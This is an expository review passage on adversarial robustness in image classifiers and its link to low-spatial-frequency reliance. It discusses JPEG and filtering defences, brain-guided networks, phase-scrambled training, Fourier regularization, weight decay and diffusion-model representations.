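Heat maps and gradients link adversarial training to low frequencies, and so do other measures. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, froze a trained network and multiplied each image's Fourier transform by an adjustable mask. They searched for the smallest mask that left the network's loss unchanged. On five ImageNet classes in greyscale, the mask for an adversarially trained network leaned more towards low frequencies than the mask for a standard one. The shift also depended on the direction of the waves, so "low" and "high" don't fully describe it.

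Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared networks with V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They showed the networks small striped patches of ten frequencies and recorded which frequencies each artificial neuron preferred. The preferences of robust networks were closer to those of V1 than those of non-robust networks.

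### Filtering the image first

If adversarial perturbations depended on fine detail, the easiest defence would be to remove that detail before classification. JPEG compression seemed well suited to this. It divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, computes the DCT of each block, and rounds every resulting value to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for high frequencies. With a step size of 20, 45 and 49 both become 40, so a perturbation that changes 45 to 49 disappears.

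Early tests looked favourable. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that compression often reversed much of the damage from FGSM, though it worked less well against larger perturbations. But the attacker in such tests computes the perturbation for the network alone, without the compression.

The earlier linear classifier with low- and high-frequency weights shows why a low-pass filter looks more effective when the attacker doesn't know about it. Removing the high frequencies stopped the unrestricted perturbation from changing the answer. But a perturbation with its whole budget at low frequencies succeeded, and the filter would leave it untouched, so an attacker who knows about the filter can use that perturbation instead.

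Blurring doesn't hinder PGD, because it is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels and PGD can compute gradients through it as through any other layer. The rounding in JPEG compression is more of an obstacle. Its output is flat between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran the real compression when computing the network's output, but computed the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. They used this and related methods to break a published set of image-transformation defences that included JPEG compression.

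Rounding can even help an attacker. In the example above, 45 rounds to 40, but raising it by 6 takes it past 50, so it rounds to 60. The attacker's change of 6 becomes a change of 20 in the network's input.

Karantzas and colleagues found that filtering adversarial images with masks learned from the original images restored the network's accuracy. This can't serve as a defence, because learning the mask requires the unperturbed image and its label.

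Filtering may still improve robustness. In the earlier example of a strong low-frequency pattern and a faint high-frequency one, dropping the faint pattern raised robust accuracy from 9% to 82%. Testing whether the same happens with photographs requires attacking the filter and network together.

### Guiding networks with brain activity

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, most directly tested whether shifting a model towards low frequencies makes it robust. They began with seven networks that had become more robust through neural guidance, which trains a network to classify images while also making its second-to-last layer respond to them like a region of the human visual cortex. Each network was guided by a different region, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), which comes much later in visual processing.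 Networks guided by later regions were generally more robust.

Of the four control networks, one had no guidance, one was guided by random noise, and two were guided by brain responses to the wrong images.

Shao and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD at seven ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255 and used the area under the resulting curve to summarize robustness. They estimated frequency reliance by attacking each network at 4/255, keeping the perturbations that succeeded, and calculating the share of their power in each frequency band. Most bands were one octave wide, with an upper limit twice the lower one.

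They then compared each network with the unguided one. The table shows the correlation between the change in a band's share and the gain in robustness, measured by Spearman's ρ. This is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness gain (ρ) |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

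With ten networks, a ρ of 0.98 means the two rankings differ only in the order of two pairs of neighbours. Robustness was associated with less power at 7–14 cycles and more at 28–56, so the pattern isn't a simple trend from low to high frequencies.

Even correlations this strong are weak evidence about causes. The shares add up to 100%, so a drop in the highest band's share must raise the share of at least one other band. The guided networks also differ mainly in how late their region comes in visual processing, so anything that changes steadily along that sequence would also correlate with robustness.

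### Imposing the bias directly

Shao and colleagues next trained new networks without brain data and used phase scrambling to bias them towards chosen frequencies. Phase scrambling preserves an image's power spectrum, which is the strength of each wave in it, but moves the waves outside a chosen band to random positions. Only the chosen band still shows the object. The label stays the same, so a network that relies on the scrambled bands will make mistakes during training.

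A mask value M between 0 and 1 controls how much each wave moves. The new phase is the angle of

M · exp(iφ) + (1 − M) · exp(iφᵣ),

where φ is the original phase and φᵣ is a random one. If the two are 90 degrees apart, M = 0.5 moves the wave by 45 degrees and M = 0.8 moves it by only 14.

In most conditions, the researchers scrambled 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. They trained five ResNet-18 networks for each setting on 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on unscrambled images. For two of the low-frequency conditions, they used masks based on Gaussian blur but did not blur the images.

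| Frequencies left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28–56 cycles | lower, and lower still with a strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles | about the same or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, one blur mask | about the same or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, several blur masks | about the same or slightly higher |
| Either 28–56 or below 3.5, chosen at random for each image | lower |
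| Everything except 28–56 cycles | lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 cycles | lower by a larger amount |

Biasing the networks towards the band with the strongest correlation therefore did harm. Perturbations against the biased networks had more power in the intended bands, so a failure to shift the bias doesn't seem to explain the harm. The last two rows also suggest that the 28–56 band matters less for robustness than the lowest frequencies do.

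The gain in robustness from shifting a network towards low frequencies may be close to zero. The paper's results section describes the low-frequency networks as comparable to or slightly better than ordinary ones, but its methods section describes all the biased networks as comparable or worse.

Training on filtered images, a more common method, did not improve robustness and gave less precise control over which frequencies the network relied on. Shao and colleagues suggest that filtering removes the unwanted frequencies from only some training images, so the network can still use them in the others, whereas scrambling makes those frequencies misleading.

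### Large shifts and small gains

Unlike the biased networks, the guided networks had started from pretrained weights. To compare the two approaches more fairly, Shao and colleagues trained two more low-frequency networks with nearly the same procedure as the guided ones. The first was biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles. It shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. The second was trained with several blur masks. It shifted up to four times as far as the guided networks and matched the robustness of the one guided by a region called LO.

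Shao and colleagues call these gains modest. The second may be more than modest, because LO is sixth in their list of seven regions and they report that robustness rises along the list. But the LO-guided network had barely shifted towards low frequencies, so something else must account for most of its robustness.

One candidate is the way a network arranges images relative to one another. The researchers took 1,000 images, measured how differently each network responded to the two images in every pair, and compared the results with brain scans of one person. Most of the frequency-biased networks were no more brain-like than ordinary ones. The strongest blur-mask condition matched two of the three brain regions tested slightly better than ordinary networks did, but much less well than the guided networks. Shao and colleagues propose that guidance makes categories easier to separate, which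 in turn leads networks to rely on low frequencies. They cite earlier work in which giving networks only coarse features of the human arrangement qualitatively reproduced the robustness gains.

### What perturbation spectra can miss

The share of a perturbation's power in a frequency band only indirectly measures how much the model relies on that band, because the attack method also shapes the spectrum. Shao and colleagues got similar profiles with other perturbation budgets, with FGSM and with an ℓ2 version of PGD. These results rule out some artefacts of taking the gradient's sign, but all these attacks follow the same gradients.

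As with Fourier sensitivity, shares don't show changes in overall sensitivity. If training divided all the linear classifier's weights by three while keeping the image's score at 2, the strongest perturbation would have the same spectrum but lower the score by 1.7 instead of 5, so the classifier would withstand it. Neural guidance could work this way.

For the 28–56 condition, the paper reports a mask centred at 4.5 octaves with a standard deviation of 0.4246. If zero octaves means one cycle per image, the mask is centred at about 23 cycles and falls to half its height at 16 and 32 cycles, so most of that range lies below the intended band. The reported values may be a misprint, since the perturbation spectra reportedly shifted as planned. If they are correct, the harmful bias was mainly towards the octave below.

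The study used one architecture and measured robustness only with PGD. Altering training images also biases a whole network at once, whereas neurons in the visual cortex are tuned to many different frequencies. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a bias built into the architecture might work better.

### A filter that stays in place

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed that brain-guided networks are more robust partly because they inherit a bias towards low frequencies. Shao and colleagues report that Li and colleagues also improved robustness by placing a fixed low-pass layer in front of a network.

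The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues claimed only a partial explanation, and a permanent filter weakens an attack before it reaches the network, which altered training images can't do. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, applied to a 224-pixel image, halves the amplitude of a wave of 28 cycles and reduces that of a 56-cycle wave to about 6%. An attacker must then make the 56-cycle wave about 16 times as strong to have the same effect on the network. After phase-scrambled training, the same wave still reaches the network at full strength.

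Shao and colleagues caution that such a layer also changes the gradients that attacks follow, so it is hard to tell whether a gain in robustness comes from reliance on low frequencies or from a less effective attack. Testing the filtered network with attacks designed for low frequencies would help distinguish the two.

### The frequencies people use

Shao and colleagues chose the 28–56 band because of research on human vision. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise in one frequency band at a time and measured how much worse people and networks became at sorting ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. People were affected mainly by noise in a band only one octave wide, the same band they use to recognize letters and striped patterns. Networks were sensitive to noise over a wider range.

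Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training widened networks' already wide bands and made them less like the human one. However, Shao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that networks that concentrated more on the human band were more robust. Although people are hard to fool, the finding gives little reason to expect a narrow mid-frequency bias like theirs to make a network robust, so the failure of that bias in the 2026 experiments is less surprising.

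The two studies also measure reliance on a frequency band differently. Adding random noise to a band shows how much a network's performance drops when that band becomes unreliable, while a PGD perturbation shows where small changes to the input most affect the network's output. The same band can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other.

### Penalizing high-frequency sensitivity

Krishnamachari and colleagues changed frequency reliance without altering the training images. Their method, Fourier regularization, adds a penalty to the training loss that depends on Fourier sensitivity, the share Pₖ of the gradient's power in each ring of frequencies. The low-frequency version minimizes

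classification loss + λ · Σ Pₖ, summed over rings with k > N/6,

where N is the image width and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For CIFAR-10, it penalizes all frequencies from ring 6 upwards.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies for a ResNet-50 after a filter removed every frequency beyond a given distance from the zero frequency.

| Training | Unfiltered | Up to 11 cycles kept | Up to 7 kept | Up to 5 kept |
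|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 19.5% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Low-frequency regularization | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |

Low-frequency regularization also helped with blur. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, a strong version raised accuracy on out-of-focus images from 59.2% to 71.5%, but accuracy on foggy images rose only from 44.6% to 46.7%. Regularization that spread sensitivity across all frequencies raised accuracy on foggy images to 59.7%.

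These tests measure robustness to missing or degraded detail, and Krishnamachari and colleagues do not report accuracy under adversarial attack. They did find that when training changed which frequencies a network was sensitive to, PGD perturbations shifted to match. For example, when they trained a network to be most sensitive to middle frequencies, the perturbations moved to those frequencies.

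Another reason not to expect adversarial robustness is that the penalty depends only on shares of the gradient's power, so a network can reduce it by becoming more sensitive to low frequencies. Suppose the gradient has a power of 1 at low frequencies and 9 at high ones. Raising the low-frequency power to 81 cuts the high-frequency share from 90% to 10%, but it also triples the gradient's norm, so a small ℓ2 perturbation can raise the loss three times as much.

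### Weight decay and blurred training images

*Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) makes a similar claim for L2 regularization (weight decay), which penalizes large weights and is unrelated to an ℓ2 perturbation budget. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised standard accuracy from 92.03% to 94.46%. It improved accuracy on blurred images by more than 6% but reduced it under Gaussian noise. Lu did not test adversarial attacks.

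Lu concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter, but the evidence is limited. In the main measurement, the high-frequency energy of the network's kernels grew during training to about 5.5 times its initial value without regularization and 2.4 times with weight decay. But weight decay shrinks weights in general, and the measurement doesn't compare high frequencies with low ones, so the balance between them may have changed much less.

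We would also not expect the noise result from a low-pass filter, which should remove much of the noise. Lu suggests that the network had specialized too narrowly in clean, smooth images.

Lu also trained a small network to fit the sum of a slow, a medium and a fast sine wave. Moderate weight decay reduced the network's fit to the slow wave by 3%, to the medium wave by 43% and to the fast wave by 34%. This experiment concerns function frequency, and doesn't show which spatial frequencies an image classifier will use.

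Training on blurred images can make networks more tolerant of blur without simply shifting their reliance to low frequencies. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that networks trained on both blurred and sharp images handled many strengths of blur. When images were filtered to a single frequency band, these networks also recognized them across a wider range of bands than the other networks tested.

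### Low-frequency perturbations without much robustness

Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise, are another way to separate low-frequency reliance from robustness. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the internal representations of a frozen diffusion model and attacked it with PGD. They compared the spectra of the resulting perturbations with the spectra of the perturbations found for a standard network and an adversarially trained one.

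On CIFAR-10, perturbations against the diffusion representations had little high-frequency content, much like those against the adversarially trained network. But the diffusion classifier was more robust than the standard network only against small perturbations, and it needed robust training to be competitive. A spectrum like that of a robust network doesn't guarantee similar robustness. Huang and colleagues also scaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so comparing the spectra doesn't show how sensitive each model is overall.

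On ImageNet, the standard network relied more on middle frequencies than the other two models did, and less on high frequencies than the standard CIFAR-10 network did. But the ImageNet diffusion model works on images compressed by a separate encoder, and the attack has to pass through that encoder. The encoder may therefore have shaped the perturbations, so their spectrum can't show which frequencies the diffusion model itself relies on.

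Huang and colleagues kept the noise used to extract the representations fixed, so that randomness wouldn't make the classifier look robust. An earlier classifier built on diffusion representations had a reported robust accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack, but this fell to 17.3% when the evaluation accounted for the classifier's random noise. As with JPEG compression, the first attack had left out part of the system.

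Using the diffusion representations as an additional target during adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.35% to 64.09% with one million synthetic images. The more robust network had smaller gradients overall, and they shrank most at low frequencies, where the network had been most sensitive.
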